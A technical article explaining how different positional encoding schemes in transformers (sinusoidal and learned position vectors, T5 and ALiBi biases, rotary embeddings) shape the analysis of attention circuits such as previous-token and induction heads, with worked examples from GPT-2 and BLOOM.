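# Positional encoding schemes and their effect on attention circuit analysis

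## Attention heads, the query-key circuit and why position must be supplied

Positional encoding gives a transformer, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, information about the order of its input. Transformers process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and their central operation, attention, compares those tokens by content. Without information about order, attention treats a sentence and a shuffled copy of it as the same collection of words. Some designs add a vector for each position to the input. Others adjust the comparison between two tokens by adding a number that depends on the distance between them. Most recent models rotate the vectors that attention compares.

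Engineers care about the choice of positional encoding mainly because it affects how well a model handles long texts. It also matters to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into parts people can understand. They call a group of parts that together perform one task a circuit. Many of the circuits they have described consist largely of attention heads, which move information between tokens. An early question about any head is whether it attends to a token because of what the token is or where it is. The point at which positional information enters the head's computation affects how cleanly researchers can answer that question and whether they can answer it from the model's weights alone.

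### The residual stream and one attention head

A model first turns each token into a vector by looking it up in a learned table, the embedding matrix W_E. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing and only holds the sum of everything written so far. It is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. A standard layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part (the MLP). The MLP works on each position separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

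An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and add their outputs to the stream independently. For the token at position i, one head does the following:

1. It multiplies the residual-stream vector xᵢ by a learned matrix W_Q to get a query qᵢ. At every position j it multiplies xⱼ by W_K to get a key kⱼ and by W_V to get a value vⱼ. These vectors are short, often 64 or 128 numbers.
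2. It takes the dot product qᵢᵀkⱼ, which is the attention score for the pair. Implementations also divide by the square root of the query's length, a constant that analysts usually fold into the matrices.
3. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every score for which j comes after i, so that no position draws on later text.
4. The softmax function exponentiates the remaining scores and divides each result by their total. This gives the attention weights, which are positive and sum to 1 for each query.
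5. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the product to the stream at position i.

Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods*, compare this to a database lookup, in which a query retrieves the value stored under a matching key. But attention returns a blend of all the values instead of a single entry. Many papers call the score an attention logit, while Serret and colleagues use "score" for the number after exponentiation.

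### The QK circuit and the OV circuit

Queries and keys are intermediate results, and the algebra is clearer without them. Substituting qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ and kⱼ = W_K xⱼ into the dot product gives

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ

The query-key (QK) circuit is the matrix W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which acts on two residual-stream vectors and determines where the head attends. The output-value (OV) circuit is the matrix W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what the head writes once it attends there. To justify separating them, Elhage and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which we run the model once, save every attention pattern, and run it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers (ignoring normalization), the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens.

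In one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues found heads that raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". These heads must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at", because one matrix determines the source word, "keep", and a separate matrix determines which words it promotes. The researchers could predict this error from the matrices alone.

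That is an example of weight-based analysis, which infers what a head does from its matrices without running the model on data. For a head in the first layer, xᵢ and xⱼ are token embeddings (if nothing else has been added to them), so W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E is a table of scores with one row for each possible query token and one column for each possible key token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. That is too many to read, but an analyst can search for the largest ones or summarize the matrix with a few statistics.

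The alternative is to study activations, the numbers a model produces on particular inputs. A researcher can record attention weights on a text, or overwrite activations and watch what changes. For example, in *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) copied residual-stream vectors from one prompt's run into another's and checked which answer the model then gave. Activations reflect everything that happens in a real forward pass, including the normalization steps that weight-based work has to approximate. However, a pattern found on one paragraph may not hold on other text.

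Position makes this weakness worse. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) note in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* that, in ordinary text, the words that matter most for predicting the next one tend to be recent. So a head that attends mostly to nearby words may be responding to their nearness or to their content, and the recorded pattern looks much the same either way.

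The weights could in principle settle the matter, but only if the formula for the attention score includes position. Elhage and colleagues mostly left position out of their equations because there were several competing ways to encode it and including them would have complicated the algebra. They still found a few heads in their one-layer models that were mainly positional. The token-by-token table is nearly useless for such a head, because the large differences between the head's scores come from a term the table omits.

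### Two facts about scores

**Adding the same constant to all of one query's scores does not change its attention weights, so only the differences between the scores matter.** The softmax turns a score s into eˢ divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the query's scores. Adding c to every score multiplies the numerator and the denominator by eᶜ, which cancels. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and so do scores of 12, 11 and 10.

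As a result, entries in different rows of the QK table are not comparable. A score of 12 for one query need not mean stronger attention than a score of 2 for another, and Elhage and colleagues say there is no clearly right way to normalize the rows. Different formulas can also describe the same head. ALiBi, for example, lowers each score in proportion to the distance between query and key, but Schröder, Gienapp and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Attention Goes Blind* that some implementations instead raise each score in proportion to the key's own position. For a given query the two versions differ by a constant, so in exact arithmetic the attention weights are identical. An analyst who saw only the second version might conclude that the head tracks absolute position. The constant cancels only because it is added to every score in the query's row, so raising a single key's score relative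 to the others does change the weights.

**Without positional information, a first-layer head cannot tell two copies of the same word apart.** Take the sentence "the dog chased the cat" and a head computing its output at "cat". The word "the" stands at positions 1 and 4. Both copies start with the same embedding, so they have the same key, and the dot product with the query for "cat" is the same number. Suppose the head's matrices give these scores:

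| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.05 |

The articles belonging to "cat" and "dog" each get 38% of the attention. Changing W_Q or W_K can raise or lower both weights but always leaves them equal, so training cannot make this head favour the nearer "the". The order of the earlier words also has no effect, so "dog the the chased cat" produces exactly the same output at "cat".

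Li (2026) states in *Position Encoding in Transformers* that, in general, shuffling the input vectors to attention without a mask only shuffles the outputs in the same way. A causal mask weakens this property, because the first "the" can attend only to itself while the second can attend to four tokens. The two copies therefore leave the first layer with different vectors, and a later layer can use the difference. Models can recover some order this way, but "cat" still attends equally to both copies in the first layer, because the mask hides neither.

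### Two test cases

A previous-token head is the simplest head that needs position. At each query position, it gives its highest score to the token immediately before, whatever the two tokens are, and copies information about that token forward. If the offset Δ is the query's position minus the key's position, the head attends to Δ = 1. Real heads are a little less exact. The one that Elhage and colleagues studied in a two-layer model attended mainly to the previous token, but also to the current token and the one two back.

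An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to what followed it. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Suppose the model has read "the dog chased the" and is about to predict the next word:

1. The previous-token head writes into the stream at each position a record of the token before it. The stream at "dog" now contains the information "preceded by *the*".
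2. At the second "the", the induction head forms its query from the current token, "the". It builds its keys from the records written in step 1, so the key at "dog" matches.
3. The head attends to "dog", and its OV circuit raises the probability that "dog" comes next.

Here the sentence continues with "cat", so the head's contribution is wrong. The same procedure is often right on text that repeats names or phrases. Elhage and colleagues tested it on sequences of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word associations don't help, and the heads still found the token that followed the earlier copy. If there is no earlier copy, they attend to a special token at the start of the text and do nothing.

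The minimal recipe is a simplification. The team later corrected one of its diagrams to show that two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Models that keep position vectors in the residual stream can also perform induction with a second algorithm, which uses the positions themselves.

A previous-token head's attention should depend strongly on Δ and almost not at all on the words. An induction head should match on content at whatever offset the earlier copy occurs (Δ = 2 in the example, but it could be 500), even though that content reached its keys through a positional head. A method that sorts heads into "position" and "content" should classify both correctly before anyone trusts it on harder cases.

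### Where each scheme enters

Rotary embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by angles proportional to their positions, are the usual choice today. Schröder and colleagues call them the default, and Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, call them the standard choice for modern language models. This claim covers only published designs. Li, whose list of models runs to August 2026, leaves GPT-4 and Qwen3.8-Max blank because their developers have not disclosed the scheme. According to *Beyond Sequence Order* (2026), the encoder ModernBERT also uses rotary embeddings, which add no position term to the input.

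Rotary encoding is the default, but some models no longer use it in every layer. Enouen and Galhotra compared eight open model families, four of which (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3) use one rotary setting throughout. Gemma 3 uses different rotation speeds in different layers, and Gemma 4 goes further by rotating only some of the dimensions in its global layers, whose heads can attend to the whole text. SmolLM3 and Command R7B have some layers with no positional encoding. Kimi K3, released in 2026, has none in any of its global attention layers and gets information about order from the gated linear layers in between, as Dawes and colleagues describe. In an attention layer without positional encoding, the score is again plain xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ, and any effect of position has to arrive through the residual stream.

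The formula an analyst works with depends on where position enters the model. Position vectors added to the input become part of x, so every matrix in the model can act on them. Elhage and colleagues added position vectors just before W_Q and W_K, which keeps them out of the values and the residual stream. Adding a position-dependent number to the attention score leaves W_QK unchanged, whereas rotating the queries and keys makes their match depend on the offset between them.

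| Where position enters | Scheme | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Input vectors | Sinusoidal or learned position vectors | Original 2017 Transformer (sinusoidal); BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 (learned) |
| Queries and keys only | Sinusoidal vectors added just before W_Q and W_K | Toy models of Elhage and colleagues |
| Attention scores | Learned bias for each range of distances | T5 |
| Attention scores | ALiBi, a fixed penalty proportional to distance | BLOOM, MPT, Falcon-RW |
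| Rotation of queries and keys | Rotary embeddings | PaLM, Llama, Qwen 2.5 and 3, Gemma 1 to 3 |
| Rotation of part of each query and key | Rotary embeddings on some dimensions | DeepSeek-V3, GLM-5, global layers of Gemma 4 |
| Nowhere, in some layers | No encoding there; other layers supply order | SmolLM3, Command R7B, Kimi K3 |

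## Position vectors added to the input

The original Transformer, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-3 all keep one vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. If tᵢ is the embedding of the token at position i and pᵢ is the vector for that position, the residual stream starts as xᵢ = tᵢ + pᵢ. For a head in the first layer, the attention score then expands into four terms:

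score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ + tᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ + pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ

| Term | Depends on | Example of what a head can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Content-content, tᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ | The two tokens | Attend from a word to earlier copies of it |
| Content-position, tᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ | The query's token and the key's position | Attend to the start of the text whenever the current token is a full stop |
| Position-content, pᵢᵀ W_QK tⱼ | The query's position and the key's token | Favour line breaks once the text is 500 tokens long |
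| Position-position, pᵢᵀ W_QK pⱼ | The two positions | Attend to the previous token |

An analyst can compute each term from the weights as a table. The content-content table is the huge token-by-token one described earlier, but the position-position table is much smaller. For GPT-2, which has 1,024 positions, it has about a million entries and fits in a single image, where a previous-token head appears as a bright line one step off the diagonal.

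The split is slightly arbitrary. Adding a vector c to every position vector and subtracting it from every token embedding moves part of the score from one term to another without changing the sums xᵢ or the model's behavior. For example, if all the position vectors share a common component, a head can use it to give nouns higher scores at every query position. Most people would call that a content preference, but it falls in the position-content term of the expansion. The usual remedy is to subtract the average position vector from every position vector and add it to every token embedding, much as an analysis of variance separates two factors by measuring each from its mean.

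### Sinusoidal vectors and a previous-token head

The 2017 Transformer computes its position vectors from a formula. It groups the d numbers of the residual stream into pairs, and pair m holds a sine and a cosine:

pᵢ = (…, sin(ω_m i), cos(ω_m i), …), with ω_m = 10000^(−2m/d)

The first pair turns by one radian per position and repeats about every 6 positions. The last pair needs roughly 60,000 positions to repeat.

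Moving k positions along the text has the same effect on a pair wherever we start. The angle-addition formulas give

sin(ω(i + k)) = cos(ωk) · sin(ωi) + sin(ωk) · cos(ωi)

cos(ω(i + k)) = −sin(ωk) · sin(ωi) + cos(ωk) · cos(ωi)

The four coefficients depend on k and ω but not on i, and together they form a rotation by the angle ωk. So a single matrix S, built from one such rotation with k = 1 for each pair, maps each position vector to the next: S pⱼ = pⱼ₊₁ for all j.

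This is enough to build a previous-token head. If W_QK acts on the position vectors as S does, the position-position term is pᵢ · pⱼ₊₁, the sum over all pairs of cos(ω_m(i − j − 1)). With the offset Δ = i − j, and with a weight a_m for each pair that the head is free to choose, this becomes

position term = Σ a_m cos(ω_m(Δ − 1))

Every cosine equals 1 at Δ = 1. Elhage and colleagues used this argument to explain how their one-layer models could contain heads that prefer a fixed offset, even though the models only have a vector for each absolute position. The rotation for k = 3 would instead give a head that looks three tokens back. A head with 64-dimensional queries can use at most 32 pairs, because each pair takes up two dimensions, and fewer are available for position if the head also compares content.

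In the earlier example, "the dog chased the cat" with the query at "cat", each "the" got 38% of the attention without position. Suppose the head also uses two pairs, with ω = 1 and ω = 0.1, each with weight 3, and that the two mixed terms are zero.

| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Offset Δ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Content term | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
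| Position term | −0.10 | 1.69 | 4.61 | 6.00 | 4.61 |
| Score | 1.90 | 2.69 | 4.61 | 8.00 | 4.61 |
| Attention weight | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Weight from the position term alone | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.16 |

There is no longer a tie. The position term alone would put 66% of the attention on the previous token, and the head's bias toward "the" raises this to 93%. Doubling both pair weights would raise the position-only figure to 89%.

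Two pairs are too few for a longer text. At Δ = 7 the fast pair has nearly completed a full turn, so the position term rises back to 5.36, higher than at Δ = 2. If their content scores were equal, the seventh token back would get about half as much attention as the previous token. Adding a pair with ω = 0.5 would fix this, since its cosine is close to −1 at Δ = 7. Real models have many such intermediate speeds. With d = 512, 64 of the 256 pairs have speeds between 1 and 0.1.

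A head need not depend only on Δ, though. W_QK can be any matrix of its rank, so a head could attend to the previous token early in the text and behave differently later. The position-position table would show this, but averaging it along its diagonals would hide it.

### Learned vectors in GPT-2

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, learned its position vectors in training instead of taking them from a formula. It was the standard test model for circuit research for several years because it was small and its weights were public. Much of what researchers know about how attention heads use position comes from studying it.

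GPT-2's position vectors are fairly close to sinusoidal. In *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, Yedidia (2023) found that three directions account for 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's 1,024 position vectors, which have 768 numbers each. In those three dimensions, the positions trace out a helix. Eight of the nine GPT-2 models that Yedidia plotted have a clear helix, including five that Stanford trained separately. GPT-2 XL is the exception, and Yedidia had no explanation for it.

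The vectors for the first and last positions don't fit the helix. Position 0 is always an outlier, so Yedidia left it out of every plot. GPT-2's heavy attention to its first token is tied to this vector. In OpenAI's models, the first hundred or so vectors are also spaced further apart than the rest and partly leave the three-dimensional space. Dropping them makes the remaining helix much cleaner.

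On a helix, moving from one position to the next takes nearly the same rotation and small step along the axis everywhere. One matrix can therefore approximate "look back k tokens" from any starting point, as in the sinusoidal case. Readers of Yedidia's post suggested that this is why training produces a helix, and that layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a common length, rules out the simpler shape of a long straight line. Nobody in that discussion tested either idea. Among other models with learned vectors, the 350-million-parameter OPT model has GPT-2's periodic pattern, but the 125-million-parameter version and the larger ones do not.

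Adding a position vector to a token embedding could make one word at position 3 look like another word at position 6. This mostly doesn't happen in GPT-2. Yedidia plotted the token embeddings alongside the position vectors and found that the token embeddings lie mostly outside the three helix dimensions. More broadly, about 30 directions capture most of the position matrix, and they largely coincide with the directions in which the token embeddings vary least. The main position directions also sit mostly on about 40 of the 768 coordinates, so the addition is close to storing token and position information side by side.

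The mixed terms can remain even when token and position directions are nearly orthogonal, because W_QK can connect a token direction on one side to a position direction on the other. Near-orthogonality lets W_Q and W_K read position without also picking up much token information, so training can set each of the four terms more or less separately.

### Positional kernels

Four tables for each head are still awkward to compare. A more convenient summary fixes the query and asks how much attention each position would get if every key held the same content. With the query vector q held fixed, the exponential turns the sum into a product:

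exp(qᵀ W_K (tⱼ + pⱼ)) = exp(qᵀ W_K tⱼ) × exp(qᵀ W_K pⱼ)

The positional kernel is the softmax of qᵀ W_K pⱼ over all positions j. It combines the content-position and position-position terms, since q contains both the query's token and its position. The attention pattern is the kernel multiplied by a content factor for each key and rescaled to sum to 1. The last row of the table in the example above is the kernel.

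The kernels in GPT-2 small's first layer come in roughly three shapes. (The usual notation gives the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.)

- **Local.** Heads 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7 put almost all the weight on the last five or so tokens. They help to recognize words that the tokenizer has split up and common short phrases.
- **Slowly decaying.** In seven heads the weight falls off gradually, typically over about 50 tokens.
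- **Nearly uniform.** Heads 0.5 and 0.11 have little preference for any position.

A head's kernel has nearly the same shape for different query tokens. It also moves with the query, as we would expect if the position-position term depends mainly on Δ. We can measure the kernel's spread as one divided by the sum of its squared weights. This equals m for a kernel spread evenly over m tokens, and about 2 for the kernel in the worked example.

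Positional kernels can distinguish heads that attend to the same content. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes three first-layer heads that give nearly all their attention to copies of the current token. One of them, head 0.1, attends less to copies that are further away. Another, head 0.5, has a nearly uniform kernel and attends to copies anywhere in the text. The two would be hard to tell apart on a short prompt.

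Six of the slowly decaying heads (0.0, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.10), often called contextual heads, also depend only weakly on content. Their kernels are so similar that an analyst can sum their OV circuits and treat the six as one unit, which writes a decaying average of the last 50 or so tokens into the residual stream. The average contains information about which words have appeared recently but very little about their order.

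This is one of the better examples of weight-based analysis. The combined circuit gives every vocabulary token a positive or negative contribution to each neuron in the first MLP. About 100 of the 3,072 neurons have a token with a contribution above 5, and most of those have top tokens that clearly belong to a topic, a language or a tone. Neuron 704, for instance, gets positive contributions from British spellings and negative ones from American spellings. The texts that activate it most strongly are price lists full of pound signs. Automated methods that used only those texts labelled it a currency neuron, which is less accurate than the description based on its weights.

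The method isn't purely weight-based, however, because the softmax denominator depends on every token in the text. The analyst has to estimate it by running the model on a little text, then hold it fixed. The analysis also fixes the query token as "the". For ordinary prose, the denominator can be off by up to about 25% in the worst heads. Predictions for individual neurons are noisy and good for little more than telling roughly when a neuron fires.

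### Layer normalization and the first MLP

The expansion assumes that the head reads tⱼ + pⱼ directly. In GPT-2 it reads the output of layer normalization, which subtracts the vector's mean, divides by a measure of its size and applies a learned scale and shift. Elhage and colleagues note that everything except the division is a fixed linear (or constant) operation, which an analyst can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division is the real problem. If sⱼ is the size of the vector at position j, the score becomes

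score(i, j) = (the four terms) / (sᵢ sⱼ)

The query's sᵢ multiplies a whole row of scores by the same factor, so it makes attention sharper or flatter without changing the order of the keys. The key's sⱼ differs between keys and depends on both the key's token and its position, so the exponential no longer splits exactly into a content factor and a position factor.

In GPT-2 small's first layer, the scaling factor stays between about 0.15 and 0.175, so treating it as constant is reasonable. Gibson (2025) found that the lengths of GPT-2's position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, and suggests that stable lengths may help the model limit distortion from this scaling. If the lengths are stable and the position vectors are nearly orthogonal to the token vectors, sⱼ depends mostly on the token, so a given token is rescaled by about the same amount at every position.

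The approximation gets worse where the position scores are large. A constant added to every key's score would normally cancel, but it doesn't when it is divided by a different sⱼ for each key. For the contextual heads, the position score is near 0 at position 500 and about 5 at position 1,000. At position 1,000, a 15% error in the scale, roughly the largest that occurs, shifts a key's score by 0.75, which is enough to double or halve its attention relative to the others. So I would trust a first-layer kernel in the middle of GPT-2's position range more than one near the end.

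The first MLP applies a nonlinear function to a mixture of token and position information, so its output does not separate into a token part and a position part. By the second layer, the residual stream is the sum of the token embedding, the position vector, the first attention layer's output and the MLP's output, so expanding an attention score gives 16 terms instead of four. The mixing is less of a problem in GPT-2 small, because the input weights of its first MLP are largely insensitive to the main position directions. Some neurons do respond mainly to position, as do some features in dictionaries trained on GPT-2's activations.

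For later layers, analysts can still estimate a kernel by averaging a head's keys at each position over about 500 texts. This assumes that the average content is the same at every position, which is false for the first few tokens, so analysts usually leave them out. The method also misses positional information that depends on the text, such as which sentence a token belongs to. The estimates agree with what is known about some heads. For example, the induction heads 5.0, 5.1 and 5.5 have nearly uniform kernels, as expected.

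Previous-token heads do not rely only on the position vectors added to the input. If we replace each group of ten position vectors in GPT-2 small with their average, neighbouring tokens within a group have the same position vector, but the model still repeats words in the right order. Its sharpest previous-token head, 4.11, keeps almost the same attention pattern. Blocking attention to the previous token at every fifth position in layers 0 to 3 disrupts that pattern. The head therefore relies on information written by earlier heads, which get it partly from the causal mask.

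The earlier previous-token heads, such as 2.2 and 3.3, don't use a peak at Δ = 1 either. Near the query, their scores rise steadily with the key's position. The mask removes everything after the query, and the heads give a low score to keys that match the query's own token, which rules out the current token. This leaves the previous token with the highest score. A slow helix can produce a steady slope much more easily than a sharp peak. If the helix turned once every 500 positions, the cosine would fall by only 0.00008 from its peak to the next position, but it would change by about 0.0126 per position where it is steepest.

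These heads therefore perform a positional function partly through their content-content term. Head 4.11 then combines their outputs, and it makes mistakes when the same token occurs twice in a row. Subtracting a fixed vector for each position would attribute most of 4.11's precision to "content". The four-term split is nearly exact in GPT-2's first layer but only approximate in later layers.

### Adding position to queries and keys only

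The Shortformer variant keeps position vectors out of the residual stream. Each attention layer adds them just before computing queries and keys, and leaves the values alone:

qᵢ = W_Q (xᵢ + pᵢ), kⱼ = W_K (xⱼ + pⱼ), vⱼ = W_V xⱼ

The original motive was efficiency, since a model can reuse stored vectors more easily when they don't contain position information. Elhage and colleagues used a sinusoidal version in their toy models because it rules out algorithms that do arithmetic on stored positions, without changing the QK matrices as rotary embeddings do.

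This arrangement makes analysis easier. The four-term expansion applies in every layer, with the same position vectors and with xᵢ in place of tᵢ. The values and the MLPs never receive pᵢ, so the OV circuit cannot copy it from one token to another. Layer normalization is also easier to handle in the first layer, where the residual stream holds only token embeddings. One can normalize the embedding matrix once and then ignore the operation, whereas GPT-2's scheme would require a separate normalized embedding for every combination of token and position.

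The content term xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ depends on the tokens alone only in the first layer. In later layers, it can also include some position information indirectly through the outputs of earlier heads. Position affects where those heads attend, which in turn affects what they output.

### Two ways to build an induction head

The induction head described earlier matches on the previous token. Researchers call this K-composition, because an earlier head's output goes into the keys.

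The other method, pointer arithmetic, uses Q-composition, in which an earlier head's output goes into the query. In "the dog chased the" it works like this:

1. At the second "the", in position 4, a duplicate-token head attends to the first "the" and copies its position vector, p₁, into the stream.
2. The induction head builds its query from p₁. Its W_QK shifts positions forward by one, so the best-matching key is the one that contains p₂. With sinusoidal vectors, this matrix is the transpose of the one that makes a previous-token head.
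3. The head attends to "dog" in position 2, and its OV circuit promotes "dog" as the next word.

The attention pattern is the same as before, but the roles of the earlier head and of the matrix connecting the two heads have changed. Pointer arithmetic needs position vectors in the values, because step 1 copies one of them. GPT-2's scheme permits both methods. The Shortformer variant permits only the previous-token match, unless the model reconstructs position in the residual stream. *Induction heads—illustrated*, a walkthrough of the circuit, raises that possibility but reports no evidence of models using it for induction. It also notes that the pointer version seems to form less easily.

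*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the previous-token version of induction heads, but for large models it defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token and raise that token's probability. A head using pointer arithmetic would pass the same test. In a comment published with the paper, Tom Lieberum used this test to find probable induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. Both models keep position vectors in the stream, and the test alone can't show which method those heads use.

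In a comment on Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that, in two-layer attention-only models, replacing the previous-token head's scores with perfect previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the head. The induction head's QK circuit depended mainly on that head's output. A simple rule for the induction head (attend to the first token and to exact matches) recovered only about 65%, and allowing for two-token matches added another 10%.

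An intervention on head 4.11 in GPT-2 small points the same way. On a prompt that asks for "ninja turtle pirate" to be repeated, the model gives "turtle" a probability of 99% after "ninja". Redirecting 4.11's attention so that the "pirate" position stores the information "preceded by *ninja*", and doubling the head's output, changes the probabilities to 65% for "pirate" and 26% for "turtle". This is only one prompt, and the doubling makes the head's effect stronger than normal, but the result shows that GPT-2 uses the previous-token route at least some of the time, even though its position vectors would allow the other route.

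## Distance biases added to attention scores

The simplest way to give a head information about distance is to leave its queries and keys alone and add a number to each score:

score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + b(Δ)

These schemes compute each attention score as a content term plus a bias b(Δ), where Δ is the offset between the query and key positions. The content term has the same form as it would with no positional encoding. The bias depends only on the offset, so a single curve describes the head's positional preference. No position vector enters the residual stream. T5 and ALiBi work this way. An older scheme that uses relative position vectors is similar, but its effect of distance also depends on the query token.

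### T5, ALiBi and relative position vectors

Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5, Google's text-to-text model, in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. Each of its attention heads has a table of 32 learned biases, each covering one offset or a range of offsets. *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) gives the exact rule for causal attention. Offsets 0 to 15 each have their own bias, and the ranges then widen. Offsets 16 to 18 share one bias, and all offsets from 113 onwards share another. In T5's encoder, where tokens can also attend to later text, half the table serves each direction and only offsets up to 7 have their own entry.

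T5 also shares these tables across layers, so a stack with 12 heads per layer has only 384 position parameters. Head 3, for example, has the same bias curve in every layer. Any difference between its attention patterns in two layers must therefore come from the content term.

ALiBi (Attention with Linear Biases) doesn't learn the curve. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, set

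b(Δ) = −mΔ

where the slope m is a positive number fixed before training. With eight heads the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With n heads they start at 2^(−8/n) and shrink by that same factor from one head to the next. Press and colleagues also tried training the slopes, but those models coped less well with texts longer than the training length. Most published ALiBi models use the default slopes in every layer, so an analyst knows each head's bias curve before looking at a single weight.

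The relative vectors came earlier. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learned a vector a_Δ for each offset up to a limit (16 in their smaller model) and added it to the key:

score(i, j) = qᵢᵀ(kⱼ + a_Δ) = xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ + qᵢᵀ a_Δ

The last term depends on the query as well as the offset. A head could use it to attend one token back from an adjective and three tokens back from a closing bracket, which a plain bias doesn't allow. Instead of one curve, the analyst needs a table with a row for each query token and a column for each offset. This is still manageable in the first layer, where 50,000 tokens and 33 offsets give about 1.65 million entries.

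O'Desky (2026), in *On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms*, proves a small lemma that makes the comparison precise. Scores of this kind split in exactly one way into a part that depends on both tokens, a part for each token alone, and a constant. Setting both stream vectors to zero isolates the constant, which for ALiBi and T5 is b(Δ). Applied to the schemes so far, the split looks like this:

| Part of the score | Position vectors in the input | Shaw's relative vectors | T5 and ALiBi |
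|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens | Same matrix everywhere | Same matrix everywhere | Same matrix everywhere |
| Query's token with position | Varies with the key's position | Varies with the offset | None |
| Key's token with position | Varies with the query's position | None | None |
| Position alone | Varies with both positions | None | b(Δ) |

In Shaw's scheme, the position term always depends on the query, but a head can still have a positional bias that is the same for every token. If all its queries share a common component q̄, then q̄ᵀa_Δ acts as a bias curve, and only (qᵢ − q̄)ᵀa_Δ differs between tokens. An analyst therefore has to subtract the average query before deciding how much of the head's positional preference depends on the token. T5 and ALiBi don't require this step because their bias b depends only on the offset. It is fixed except for a constant that can be added at every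 offset without changing the softmax output.

### One matrix and one curve

As with GPT-2's positional kernels, the attention weight on key j is proportional to a product:

exp(xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ) × exp(b(Δ))

For ALiBi the second factor is e^(−mΔ), which is why *Selective Rotary Position Embedding* (2025) interprets the scheme as ordinary attention with exponential decay. The slopes give very different rates of decay:

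| Slope | Factor at Δ = 1 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 100 | Offset at which the factor halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.61 | 0.007 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 1.4 |
| 1/16 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.002 | 11 |
| 1/256 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 177 |

Because the bias is in the same units as the content score, we can also calculate how much higher a distant key's content score must be for it to get the same attention as the current token. For a key ten tokens back, the difference is 5 in the head with slope 1/2 and 0.04 in the head with slope 1/256. By the measure of spread used for GPT-2's positional kernels, a slope of 1/2 covers about 4 tokens and a slope of 1/256 about 512, provided the text is long enough.

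Unlike the split for GPT-2, the split between the content term and the distance bias is exact in every layer. Layer normalization changes the content term but cannot affect the bias. Computing an attention weight still requires the softmax denominator, but computing the ratio between two keys' weights does not, since the denominator cancels.

ALiBi adds its bias after dividing the content scores by the square root of the query dimension. If an analyst leaves that division out of W_QK, the content scores in BLOOM-7B1, whose query vectors have 128 dimensions, come out about 11 times too large relative to the bias.

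O'Desky used the single matrix W_QK to study 1,920 heads in two BLOOM models without running either on text. The method splits W_QK into symmetric and antisymmetric parts and uses the eigenvalues of the symmetric part. A token tends to score highly against a copy of itself if the positive eigenvalues dominate, and low if the negative ones do. Positive eigenvalues dominate in about 30% of heads in BLOOM-3B and 23% in BLOOM-7B1, compared with 35% to 79% in ten models with learned position vectors.

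Heads in the other models may use some of their positive eigenvalues to match nearby positions, which BLOOM's heads don't need to do. But the models also differ in training data and size, and O'Desky doesn't test the idea. For the two rotary models in the survey, the comparison covers only the matrix at offset 0.

### Previous-token and induction heads

ALiBi's bias is largest at Δ = 0 for every slope, so position alone always favors the current token over the previous one. A T5 head has a separate bias for Δ = 1, which can be the largest. The sentence "the dog chased the cat" illustrates the difference, with the query at "cat" and the same content scores as before. The T5-style head in this example has a bias of 6 at Δ = 1 and 0 elsewhere.

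| Key position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the | dog | chased | the | cat |
| Offset Δ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Content term | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| ALiBi bias, slope 1/2 | −2 | −1.5 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| ALiBi attention weight | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
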